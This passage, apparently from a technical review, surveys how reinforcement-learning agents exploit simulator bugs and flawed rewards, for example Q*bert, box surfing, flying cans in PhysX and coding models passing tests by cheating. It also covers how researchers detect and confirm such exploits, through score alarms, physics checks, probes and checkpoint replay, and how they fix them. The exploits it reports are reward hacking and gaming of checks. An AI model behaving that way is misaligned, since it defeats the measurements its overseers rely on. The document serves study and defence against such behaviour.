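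The cartwheels in HalfCheetah eventually scored about four times as much as an ordinary run, and the Q\*bert bug more than 40 times as much. A log of each batch's highest score would probably have caught the Q\*bert bug the first time it occurred, and the cartwheels once an agent could do them well. In Deng and colleagues' coding runs, the highest score could not reveal an exploit, because a correct solution scored as much as a successful exploit.

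How much warning an alarm gives depends on how the exploit spreads. If the exploit starts at a rate of one in 10,000 and spreads by simple selection, an alarm set at 14 percent goes off 1.8 units of time before onset, after about 7.4 units without warning. Under a plain policy gradient, it goes off 9.5 units before onset, after about 10,000 units without warning. If the exploit's reward is ten times the baseline, the average triggers an alarm much earlier, about 5.9 units before onset under selection and 360 under the plain gradient.

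Alarms also go off by chance. An average lands more than three standard errors above its expected value in about one update out of 740, or 13 to 14 times in 10,000 updates. Even an agent that learns nothing sets about ten record scores over the same period. Chance records usually win by a small margin, so the size of a record is more informative than its occurrence. But game scores can have much longer tails than a bell curve, and a legitimate bonus round may look just like an exploit.

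### Where agents go

An agent's unusual location or movement can reveal an exploit, regardless of how much reward the exploit earns. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) built a small map for a shooter game in which one wall had no collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. Agents earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away. The learning agents found a shortcut through the wall, which a scripted agent following the game's navigation mesh never used.

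Bergdahl and colleagues published heat maps of the agents' positions after 5 million steps, after 30 million steps and at the end of training. Early visits were spread evenly over the map, but by the end the agents kept to a nearly optimal path. Agents wandering that widely probably went through the missing wall by chance, so the earliest map may already have contained the evidence. But a viewer could not tell a few such visits from the rest without knowing which wall should have stopped the agents.

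A program could do better by counting moves between places separated by a wall. The correct count is zero, so one such move is enough to raise an alarm. Checking whether agents had left the navigation mesh would not have been enough, since they can also leave it legitimately by jumping or climbing.

It is hard to tell whether the middle map came before the jump. The reward reached half of its maximum after 70.8 million frames and 80 percent after 88.2 million. The heat maps give training time in steps, and a step could be either one frame or one action, which the agents repeated for three frames. The middle map, at 30 million steps, could show the agents at 30 million frames, well before the reward reached half of its maximum, or at 90 million, just after it reached 80 percent.

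On another map, agents got stuck in five spots, and the researchers could identify all five by eye after marking where episodes timed out. On a third map, which had moving platforms, agents reached one distant goal only at the end of training, because they first had to learn to jump across two thin ledges. A new spot on a heat map can therefore be a sign of skill rather than an exploit. Broad statistics, on the other hand, can miss an exploit, as the box-movement statistic nearly did in hide-and-seek.

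### Energy, penetration depth and joint speed

Physical quantities could give a warning before the first occurrence, because a fault in the simulator exists whether or not any policy exploits it. In a sound simulation, the energy of a body can't rise by more than the work that motors and outside forces do on it:

$$E_{t+h} - E_t \le W_t$$

A program can log any surplus energy at each time step. Explicit Euler integration produces a small surplus even when bodies move slowly, so a log of Sims's simulator would have shown a steady surplus from ordinary swimming before any creature evolved to twitch. Researchers can also check for the fault before training by moving the bodies at random over a wide range of speeds. With better integrators, energy still fluctuates slightly up and down, so the check needs a tolerance or an average over many steps.

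Penetration depth is the distance one body has sunk into another. A small body can skip a wall only if it covers the wall's full thickness in one time step. An alarm set to a penetration depth of half the wall's thickness can go off at half that speed, before anything has passed through. Cheney's soft robots would probably have set off such an alarm when their lowest cells sank into the ground.

Joint speed is simpler to log, because many policies already receive it as an input. Twitching requires fast joints, and a researcher can compare the fastest oscillation with the integrator's stability limit. But fast joints aren't always a sign of an exploit, and a policy that sprints well would also be flagged.

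These arguments come from mechanics. The published accounts of the swimmers, soft robots and cartwheels don't include logs of energy, penetration depth or joint speed up to onset, so nobody can check how early these quantities would have changed. Monitoring them would also have missed several exploits. Q\*bert has no energy to measure, and in box surfing the agent was moved by an outside force that the designers had written, so its work belongs in *W* and the energy balances.

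### Sharp changes between small and large agents

An influential claim that exploits come with little warning is based on how performance changes with network size. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They increased the size of the neural networks and compared measured performance with true performance. True performance fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it dropped sharply at a certain network size.

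In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a motorway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but large ones stopped the car on the ramp, so drivers there waited while the more numerous cars on the motorway drove faster. The fault was a badly chosen reward, not a simulator exploit. In *Riverraid*, some agents did exploit a bug, which held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on. This earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting.

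Each point on these curves represents a separately trained agent. A sharp change between two network sizes means results from small networks are a poor guide to large ones. It doesn't show that behaviour changed abruptly within a training run, or that there would have been no warning during the run.

Pan and colleagues also examined how closely measured performance correlated with true performance over 30 episodes of the same policy. The correlation was usually strong early in training and remained fairly strong in trained agents, including some whose true performance had worsened. A high correlation early in training therefore does not rule out a later decline in true performance.

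They then proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector gets a trusted policy, usually a small network, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. The three baseline detectors measure how differently the two policies would act in the same states, using either the average difference over an episode or its range. The percentages below are the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%.

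| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merging, only part of the road counted | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
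| COVID, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. The samples are also small. The first row compares seven problematic policies with three acceptable ones, or 21 pairs, so a single pair changes the result by almost five points. The detectors judged finished policies. A large difference from a trusted policy can also mean that the new policy is better.

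### Warnings from inside language models

More recent studies of language models follow single training runs, so they can show whether a signal came before the exploit. Beigi and colleagues questioned a coding model about the same solutions at each saved checkpoint. The model's score for judging whether a solution was correct passed their threshold near step 27, its score for predicting whether the tests would accept it near step 47, and its score for explaining the exploit near step 103. The exploit rate reached a lasting 25 percent near step 164. Measurements of the network's internal activity passed the same milestones a few steps earlier.

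That is a long lead over widespread exploitation, but not over the first occurrence. In one example, the model was already using the exploit at step 40 and treated its solution as correct. It couldn't explain the exploit well until about 60 steps later. The ability to judge correct solutions did come earlier, but it would presumably also improve in a run without a loophole.

Researchers closed two of the three loopholes available to a model that already cheated. The model's explanations of the remaining loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before it used that loophole more often. This lead was shorter than when the model had more to learn.

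Internal signals may add little when the exploit is easy to recognise. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small Qwen model trained on arithmetic with a planted bug in the reward checker. Probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity, detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did output checks such as string matching. The model learned only obvious cheats, so the test could not show whether probes help with subtle ones.

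EleutherAI tried to measure how likely a model was to use an exploit before it had done so. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words from a copy they had trained to cheat, and let the model finish. They then weighted each successful exploit by how likely the model was to have written that opening on its own, relative to the copy. If the copy produces an opening one time in ten and the model would produce it one time in a million, a success counts as one hundred-thousandth of an exploit. This technique, called importance sampling, can in principle estimate rates far too low to measure by counting exploits in ordinary samples.

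The early estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low, because most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning with no hint of cheating. The trend over the first few checkpoints was more useful. It separated all six cases in which an exploit later became common from ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from a model that had never trained on examples of cheating, so telling the two groups apart was much easier than predicting the outcome of a single run.

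Training programs already log other quantities that might help. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises researchers to watch the entropy (randomness) of the model's output, the spread of rewards, the distance from the starting model and the size of the updates. According to the guide, these give 30 to 100 steps of warning in most failed runs before the reward visibly breaks. The advice may not carry over to exploits, because they make the reward go up. The guide treats a collapse in the spread of rewards as an early warning, but a successful exploit would cause that collapse only after onset, when nearly all episodes use it and score alike.

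### Critical slowing down

Some systems become statistically restless before they tip from one state into another. After a small disturbance, a system in a stable state returns to it. As the state loses its stability, the return takes longer, which is called critical slowing down. In the simplest model, *x* is the distance from the stable state, *a* is the fraction of it that remains after one step, and ε is a random disturbance with variance σ²:

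$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \text{variance of } x = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}$$

The autocorrelation, the correlation between one value and the next, is *a*. When *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance quadruples. At 0.99, the variance is almost 38 times its value at 0.5. A researcher who sees both statistics rise can suspect that a tipping point is near, but can't tell from them what will happen after it.

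*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three mechanisms of abrupt change. In bifurcation-induced tipping, changing conditions make the system's current state unstable. In noise-induced tipping, a random fluctuation carries the system out of a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. Critical slowing down belongs to the bifurcation case. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) notes that a purely noise-induced transition does not involve approaching a bifurcation, and cites the view that we therefore have no reason to expect the usual indicators before it.

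Past records can still seem to contain a warning. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, simulated thousands of time series and selected those that happened to make a large excursion. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise beforehand, even in a model with only one stable state, where no tipping was possible. The rise was part of the excursion, so any warning comes very late. The wait for an excursion of size *L* under noise of strength σ grows like exp(L²/σ²), but the excursion lasts only about log(L/σ). Going from L/σ = 3 to 4 makes the wait about 1,100 times as long and the excursion only 26 percent longer.

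The first occurrence of an exploit is mostly this kind of chance event. Until it happens, nothing weakens the ordinary policy. The cartwheel fits especially well, because agents needed luck to get past the low-scoring stumble. After the first occurrence, under the simple growth laws, the policy isn't stable, because the exploit is already spreading, but too slowly for anyone to notice.

Critical slowing down is more plausible if an exploit's payoff starts negative and turns positive during training, as may have happened with box surfing once the hiders locked the ramps. While the payoff is negative, updates suppress the exploit and random exploration keeps bringing it back, so its rate fluctuates around a low value. As the payoff approaches zero, the updates pull the rate back more weakly, so fluctuations should last longer. But the longer fluctuations would appear mainly in a log of the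 exploit rate, which a researcher can't keep without already knowing about the exploit.

Prime Intellect came close to directly testing for rising variance in reinforcement learning. In its runs with the planted word "silver", the variance of the hidden reward stayed near zero, then climbed steeply for about 20 steps and peaked within two steps of the point at which half of the answers contained the word. The variance peaks near that point because it is proportional to *p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the share of answers containing the word, and this is largest when *p* is one half. The climb came before onset, but it reflected a growing mixture of two behaviours rather than a slower return to a stable state.

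*The RL Perceptron* describes critical slowing down in a mathematical model of policy learning. Learning takes longer and longer to finish as the penalty for wrong decisions approaches a critical value. This slowdown appears when runs with different penalties are compared, so it gives no warning within a single run.

More direct evidence comes from grokking, in which a neural network suddenly gets good at new examples long after it has learned its training examples. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports 13 runs on a language task called SCAN. Twelve grokked, and in 11 of those a measure of the geometry of the training problem spiked beforehand. The spike came about halfway through the wait before grokking at the highest learning rate, and 2.6 percent of the way through at the lowest. Only one run failed to grok, so the experiment provides little evidence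 about false alarms. The networks also learned from a fixed set of examples and did not have to discover a behaviour by accident.

A competing account, *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), treats the jump as a chance escape driven by noise in the updates, and predicts that larger batches delay it. Exploits seem to behave differently. In the coding runs, larger groups of answers could make them appear sooner, and the hide-and-seek agents needed large batches to reach even the ramp defence.

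The absence of slowing down before a change would not prove that the change was due to chance. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that the indicators of slowing down may emerge only very close to the tipping point. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) finds that slowing down can be detected only if it affects the quantity being measured. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes systems in which the basin of stable states narrows and its sides get steeper, so that two of the indicators, variance and autocorrelation, fall before the shift instead of rising.

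Choosing only runs that ended in an exploit would repeat a mistake that Boettiger and Hastings had described in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). The chance of seeing a signal before a known shift is not the chance of a shift after a signal. Suppose that 5 percent of runs develop an exploit, and that a signal appears in 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the others. Then

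$$P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 0.17$$

so five out of six alarms are false. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) applies this reasoning to honey bees and asks whether the signals distinguish colonies that later collapse from colonies that survive. As its title indicates, they were not good enough to act on.

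### Replaying saved checkpoints

Researchers could find out what came before a known exploit by testing the run's checkpoints (saved copies of the policy). They would write a detector for the exploit, let each checkpoint play many episodes without further training, and measure how often the exploit occurs. They could also compute scores, heat maps and physical quantities from the same episodes.

About 3/p episodes are needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing an exploit at least once if it occurs at rate *p* per episode. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is 30,000 episodes. At that rate, 100,000 episodes would yield about ten exploits, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third. This would take little compute compared with training. The hide-and-seek run completed 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours, so at the same speed, 100,000 episodes would take less than two minutes, and testing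 50 checkpoints would take little more than an hour. Each checkpoint would need to play against opponents from the same stage of training.

For rarer exploits, researchers can measure the success rate of each step separately. If box surfing took five steps that each succeeded one time in twenty, collecting ten complete examples would take about 32 million episodes. Researchers could instead run 1,000 episodes for each step, starting from situations in which the agent has just completed the previous one. Those 5,000 episodes would give a similarly precise estimate of how often the whole exploit occurs. This works only if the starting situations resemble those the policy reaches by itself.

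EleutherAI's counts at saved checkpoints come close to this design, though without reinforcement learning. The four kinds of exploit that emerged late didn't appear at all in roughly 4,000 attempts at an early checkpoint, which shows only that their combined rate was probably below 0.08 percent. When they did appear, their measured rate was 0.1 percent, so they may have been almost as common at the early checkpoint.

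*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) analyzed saved networks from the training of a simulated two-legged walker, though this case did not involve an exploit. It calculated which states were critical for each network, meaning that the choice of action there mattered most. In two examples, scores rose rapidly soon after the network's critical states began to match those of the final network. Nobody could have used this as a warning at the time, because the comparison requires the final network.

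The same replay on runs that never developed the exploit would show how often each candidate precursor gives a false alarm. Researchers could also resume training from each checkpoint several times with different random seeds. If the resumed runs all reach onset at about the same step, the checkpoint already contained something that determined the timing and that is worth trying to measure. If some runs reach onset quickly and others never do, even a perfect measurement of that checkpoint could have given only a probability of onset.

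## How can an exploit be told from real progress, and does fixing it help?

A simulated walker whose average score doubles within fifty updates may have learned to run, or it may have found a fault in the ground contact. Either can produce a flat score curve followed by a sharp rise. The gain may also be due to chance. In *PhySA* (2026), a project on smoother humanoid walking, one training run cut joint acceleration by 59.5 percent. Three repeat runs cut it by an average of only 7.2 percent, which chance could easily explain. Three runs in another physics engine cut it by an average of 2.2 percent. Without the repeats, the small reduction in the second engine could have looked like evidence that the first run had exploited a simulator fault.

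Several checks can narrow down the explanation. The cheapest takes a few minutes, and the most expensive needs a real robot.

### Watching episodes from before and after the jump

Watching the agent exposed the StarCraft escape and the Q\*bert bug. This works best when policies saved before and after the jump are started from the same positions, and when the episodes watched include random ones as well as the best. In *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026), researchers inspected episodes by hand to check that agents were really manipulating the objects. They concluded that agents can succeed through simulator artefacts even when the physics is implausible.

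Strange behaviour can also be a real discovery. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that broke the conventions of the game. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who worked on the program, recalls that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant. Go's rules are exact, so a move that wins in the program also wins on a real board, but a behaviour that works in simulated physics may not work in the real world.

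Some simulator faults happen too fast for video to capture. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode from RoboTwin, a benchmark for simulated robot arms. After the robot put a can in a basket and let go, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s within one 4-millisecond time step, and the can flew out. The step fell between two camera frames, so the video shows the can flying but not what launched it.

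### Comparing the result with a ceiling

The can fails a simple calculation. An object that drops a height Δz from rest reaches a speed of at most

$$v = \sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$$

The can would have had to fall about 25 metres to reach 22 m/s. Zhou and colleagues' auditing program, SimuGuard, flags an object that moves more than 1.5 times as fast as its fall allows, unless a push from the robot explains the speed. Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can task physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, however, only 26 and 30 percent of the flags that people checked were real faults, so a person still has to review the flags.

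Software performance has upper limits too. If a graphics processor can read 2,000 gigabytes per second from memory, a kernel that must read one gigabyte needs at least half a millisecond. A shorter measured time means the kernel skipped work or the timer is wrong.

A ceiling can't expose an exploit whose score is also possible by honest means, such as box surfing or a faked coding test.

### Rerunning the policy with a smaller time step

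A score that comes from integration errors should shrink with the time step. For this test, a researcher keeps the trained policy, halves the step *h* and holds each action for twice as many steps, so that the policy still acts at the same rate. If the excess score grows with the square of the step, as the free energy does in the contact-spring model, two measurements give an estimate of the score without the error:

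$$S_0 \approx \frac{4\,S(h/2) - S(h)}{3}$$

Suppose a runner averages 50 m/s with a time step of 0.01 s and 20 m/s with 0.005 s. The formula then gives 10 m/s. A third run at 0.0025 s should average about 12.5 m/s, and if it doesn't, the error doesn't follow the assumed rule.

A policy can also do worse in this test without exploiting anything. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Event-Driven Multi-Agent Decision Processes* (2017) describes policies trained with fixed time steps of 0.1 to 10 seconds and then tested in a simulator that moves from one event to the next. Policies trained with steps longer than one second did substantially worse, because they had learned a poor approximation of the timing from the coarse steps.

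A smaller time step can make a fault worse. Zhou and colleagues traced the flying can to a false contact in the physics engine PhysX. Its collision code treats very small triangles as unusable, and the thin basket wall contained some. The engine therefore reported that the can and basket overlapped, typically by 21.5 mm, when there was actually a gap between them. PhysX removes an overlap within one step, which requires a speed of about 5.4 m/s with a 4 ms step and would require about 10.8 m/s with a 2 ms step. In a stress test, adding solver iterations, which normally makes a simulation more accurate, raised the can's typical exit speed from 8.8 to 16.8 m/s.

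SimuGuard makes this check more precise by replaying an episode's recorded actions exactly and changing one setting just before the suspicious contact. The researchers limited the speed at which the engine could push the object away and replayed one policy's episodes on five container tasks. Of 40 failures with a suspicious contact, 21 became successes. Of 19 successes with a suspicious contact, 10 became failures, partly because the original contact had sometimes thrown a can that landed back in the basket. Nothing suggests that this policy had learned to trigger the fault, but reinforcement learning in the same engine could train a policy to repeat such lucky throws.

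These reruns can't detect a mistake in the rules of the simulated world, such as the one behind box surfing.

### Rerunning the policy in another engine

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated humanoid to imitate 14 recorded motions. An attempt failed if the average position error of the humanoid's body parts ever exceeded half a metre. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for policies trained in a single simulator.

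| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | IsaacSim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100 | 32.1 | 22.9 | 50.0 |
| IsaacSim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 60.0 | 3.6 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 100 | 12.1 |

The policies trained in IsaacSim succeeded in 95.7 percent of attempts there and 3.6 percent in MuJoCo. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the different assumptions built into each simulator and report no exploit, though the same drop would look like strong evidence of one if the policies' score had jumped during training. The result also depends on which second simulator is used, since the same policies succeeded in 60 percent of attempts in Genesis.

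A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence of an exploit. Suppose a policy that uses no exploit fails in the new engine 96 percent of the time, and one that uses an exploit always fails. A researcher who thought an exploit 50 percent likely before the test should think it 51 percent likely after a failure. Testing the policy from before the jump as well is more informative. If the new policy also beats the old one in the second engine, at least part of the gain is probably real, even if both score lower there than in the original engine.

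One simulator setting can decide whether a policy still works in another engine. *SKooP* (2026) moved policies for a legged robot from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo. Isaac Gym sets the motors' rotor inertia to zero by default, and with that value the policies failed in MuJoCo. With a small positive value, none of the reported test episodes failed. Engines also give different results when no policy is involved. *RFW-W* (2026) describes drop tests on 2,257 objects in four engines, and all four gave the same pass-or-fail result for only 80.77 percent of the objects.

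A policy can pass this test and still depend on an exploit if both engines share the fault. The simulators SAPIEN and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, for example, and Zhou and colleagues found thrown objects in benchmarks built on each. Box surfing would also still work in a new engine if researchers kept their rule for pushing the agents.

Researchers can also reverse the test and run a policy they trust inside a simulator they doubt. Singh did this with learned simulators of a four-legged robot, as a secondary test in the audit. The trusted policy's performance was a good guide to which simulators would produce walking policies.

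### Testing on a robot or in the original game

A real robot can't gain energy from a simulator's arithmetic, so testing on hardware exposes physics exploits that might also work in a second physics engine. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compares policies trained with and without random variation in the simulated physics. A policy trained without it averaged 2.6 m/s in simulation and survived about as often as the others. Under such policies, the real bicycle vibrated strongly and fell at once. The policies may have exploited unrealistically precise simulated motors, or they may have just learned to ride a slightly different bicycle, so a failure on hardware can still be hard to interpret.

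Using real hardware doesn't correct a badly chosen reward. A real boat would also circle in a lagoon if it were rewarded for each target it hit and someone kept replacing the targets. The evolved radio showed that hardware doesn't correct a poor measurement either.

For a game agent, the equivalent test is to run it in the original game without the training software. The StarCraft agents would lose their escape route, and a hallucinated Oracle would not count as the real one in NetHack itself. But the Q\*bert agent would still get its points in any version of the game that contains the bug.

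### Patching the world or the reward

Researchers who confirm an exploit can repair the simulated world, stop rewarding the behaviour, vary the physics, or end episodes before the exploit earns reward. A repair works best when it corrects the cause of the fault. After Zhou and colleagues corrected the threshold in PhysX's collision code, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the container tasks, up from 89. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed, with 719 successes out of 780 compared with 721 before the repair.

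The researchers also tried a cruder fix, limiting how fast the engine could separate any two bodies throughout each episode. Success on one task fell from 90 to 50 percent, though only two of the 20 original episodes on that task had contained the fault. They didn't retrain the policies after either fix, so the results don't show whether an agent would have found another exploit.

Agents found other exploits in hide-and-seek, and in *Road Runner* after Saunders and colleagues blocked the usual way of dying. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) gives the best measure of how long this can go on. The team, at the games company Electronic Arts, trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Twenty ordinary training runs found only two strategies in total.

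The researchers then trained a series of 30 agents, each from scratch. Once an agent had settled on a strategy, later agents earned nothing for scoring with the same type of shot from within two metres of the same spot. All of the first ten agents found a strategy that scored in at least 10 percent of attempts, as did six of the next nine and three of the last eleven. Some of these 19 strategies may be good hockey rather than exploits. But in the method's first trial, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found.

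The ban on known strategies also had gaps. In a second series, one agent learned to shoot from two different places, and about a third of its shots fell outside the forbidden circle around the shots' average position. Some agents scored without taking a shot, and the software did not record these goals at first. Changing the reward did not fix the goalie's weaknesses, so human players could still exploit them.

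Confirming that a fix worked is difficult. The two series found partly different strategies in the same game, so an exploit's absence from a new run may be luck. If the exploit still works and one run in five would find it, researchers need 14 runs to bring the chance that all of them miss it below 5 percent. Rerunning the old exploiting agent doesn't confirm the fix either, because a slight change in the goalie's behaviour can make the agent fail without removing the weakness. Fuchs and colleagues therefore recommend that human testers imitate the exploit.

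### Randomising the physics

In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new values for properties such as friction, mass and motor delay, often at the start of each episode. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes it as a way to stop a policy from overfitting to one simulation. An exploit that needs an exact combination of values then works in only some episodes.

Suppose it works in a fraction *w* of the randomised worlds, where it adds *D* points, and costs *C* points in the rest. Exploiting still pays on average if

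$$w > \frac{C}{C + D}$$

The walker that can gain 1,000 points by exploiting, and loses its usual 100 when the trick fails, comes out ahead on average if *w* exceeds about 9 percent. Randomisation should therefore work well against exploits that gain little and break easily, but poorly against those that gain a lot.

The best-known measurements come from OpenAI's robot hand. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) reports how many times in a row the real hand turned an object to a requested position. The median was 13 for a policy trained with every kind of randomisation, 2 without randomised physics, and 0 with no randomisation. This is strong evidence that randomisation helps a policy work on a real robot, but only indirect evidence about exploits, because the researchers did not measure how often a policy relied on a simulator fault. The other randomisation studies cited here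 also provide only indirect evidence about exploits.

Randomising values also leaves the engine's code unchanged, including its integrator and contact solver. When Lei and colleagues tested this limit on one motion, policies trained with randomised values in a single simulator succeeded in 10 percent of attempts in MuJoCo, which wasn't used in training. Training in both IsaacGym and IsaacSim also gave a 10 percent success rate, and adding Genesis raised it to 100 percent. Over all 14 motions, training in the three simulators gave 56.4 percent. Adding a simulator didn't always help, though. Training in IsaacSim and Genesis gave 10 percent over the 14 motions, slightly less than training in Genesis alone.

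Too much or too little randomisation can worsen ordinary performance. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares how far a humanoid's forward speed strayed from the requested speed under three ranges of randomisation. The error was 0.35 m/s with a narrow range, 0.20 m/s with a medium one and 0.27 m/s with a wide one. The paper attributes the higher error with the wide range to overly cautious policies. Randomisation also takes time, and most of the robot hand's training went into making the policy robust to different physics.

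*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) found that drawing every simulator setting with equal probability can produce poor and inconsistent policies. Its method trains more often in worlds where the policy behaves most differently than in a reference simulator. The paper used this comparison to improve training, but it might also help to find exploits, since a policy that depends on a fault should behave very differently once the fault no longer helps.

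### Ending episodes early

Ending the episode when a robot falls, leaves the arena or exceeds a speed limit stops an exploit from earning any further reward. This rule is easy to write, but it can lead the agent to end episodes on purpose. If an agent expects to lose one point on each of the remaining 900 steps, it can avoid that loss by falling over at once. A sufficiently large penalty for ending early, or a small reward for every step survived, removes that incentive.

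The rule also requires a reliable detector. The learned simulator that Singh audited uses a neural network to detect when the robot has fallen. The recording that came with the simulator covers 200 seconds of walking and contains no falls, so a network trained only on that recording would have no examples of a fall.

Ending episodes early can also rule out a legitimate solution, as the limit on torso height did with the humanoid's slide on its hips. Whether to keep such a limit depends on the purpose of the run. Sliding on its hips is useless for a robot that must carry a tray, but it could be the best gait available to one with two damaged feet.

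### Looking for faults on purpose

For people who test games and simulators, an exploit is a useful finding. At Electronic Arts, Bergdahl and colleagues used learning agents to find faults such as the missing collision mesh.

In *PHYFU*, Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) searched for faults in physics engines without training an agent. They used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Their test relies on the physical law that, in a system without friction or chaos, two different starting states under the same outside forces can't lead to the same final state.

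PHYFU simulates a system from a valid starting state, shifts that state slightly and simulates it again. It then adjusts the shift to make the two final states match, using the engine's gradients, which describe how the final state depends on the starting state. If the final states match while the starting states remain clearly different, the engine has miscalculated the motion. If the final states never match, the gradients are wrong.

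PHYFU tested four physics engines, Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble, on two scenarios each, with 10,000 inputs per scenario. Of these inputs, 5,932, or about 7 percent, produced errors. Even balls bouncing between walls caused between 427 and 1,183 errors per engine. Some faults appeared only when several objects collided at once. PHYFU found 13 to 195 percent more errors when it prioritized starting states unlike those that had already passed.

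These numbers don't measure how exploitable the engines are, because many inputs may trigger the same bug and a wrong gradient gives an agent no free energy. The law also applies only without friction, so the method can't test the foot contacts that walking depends on. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) adds that such methods tend to be isolated techniques, poorly suited to complicated failures that emerge while a simulation runs. A fuzzer may miss a fault that a policy reaches only after hundreds of well-timed movements, though it can find faults that no reward would lead an agent to.
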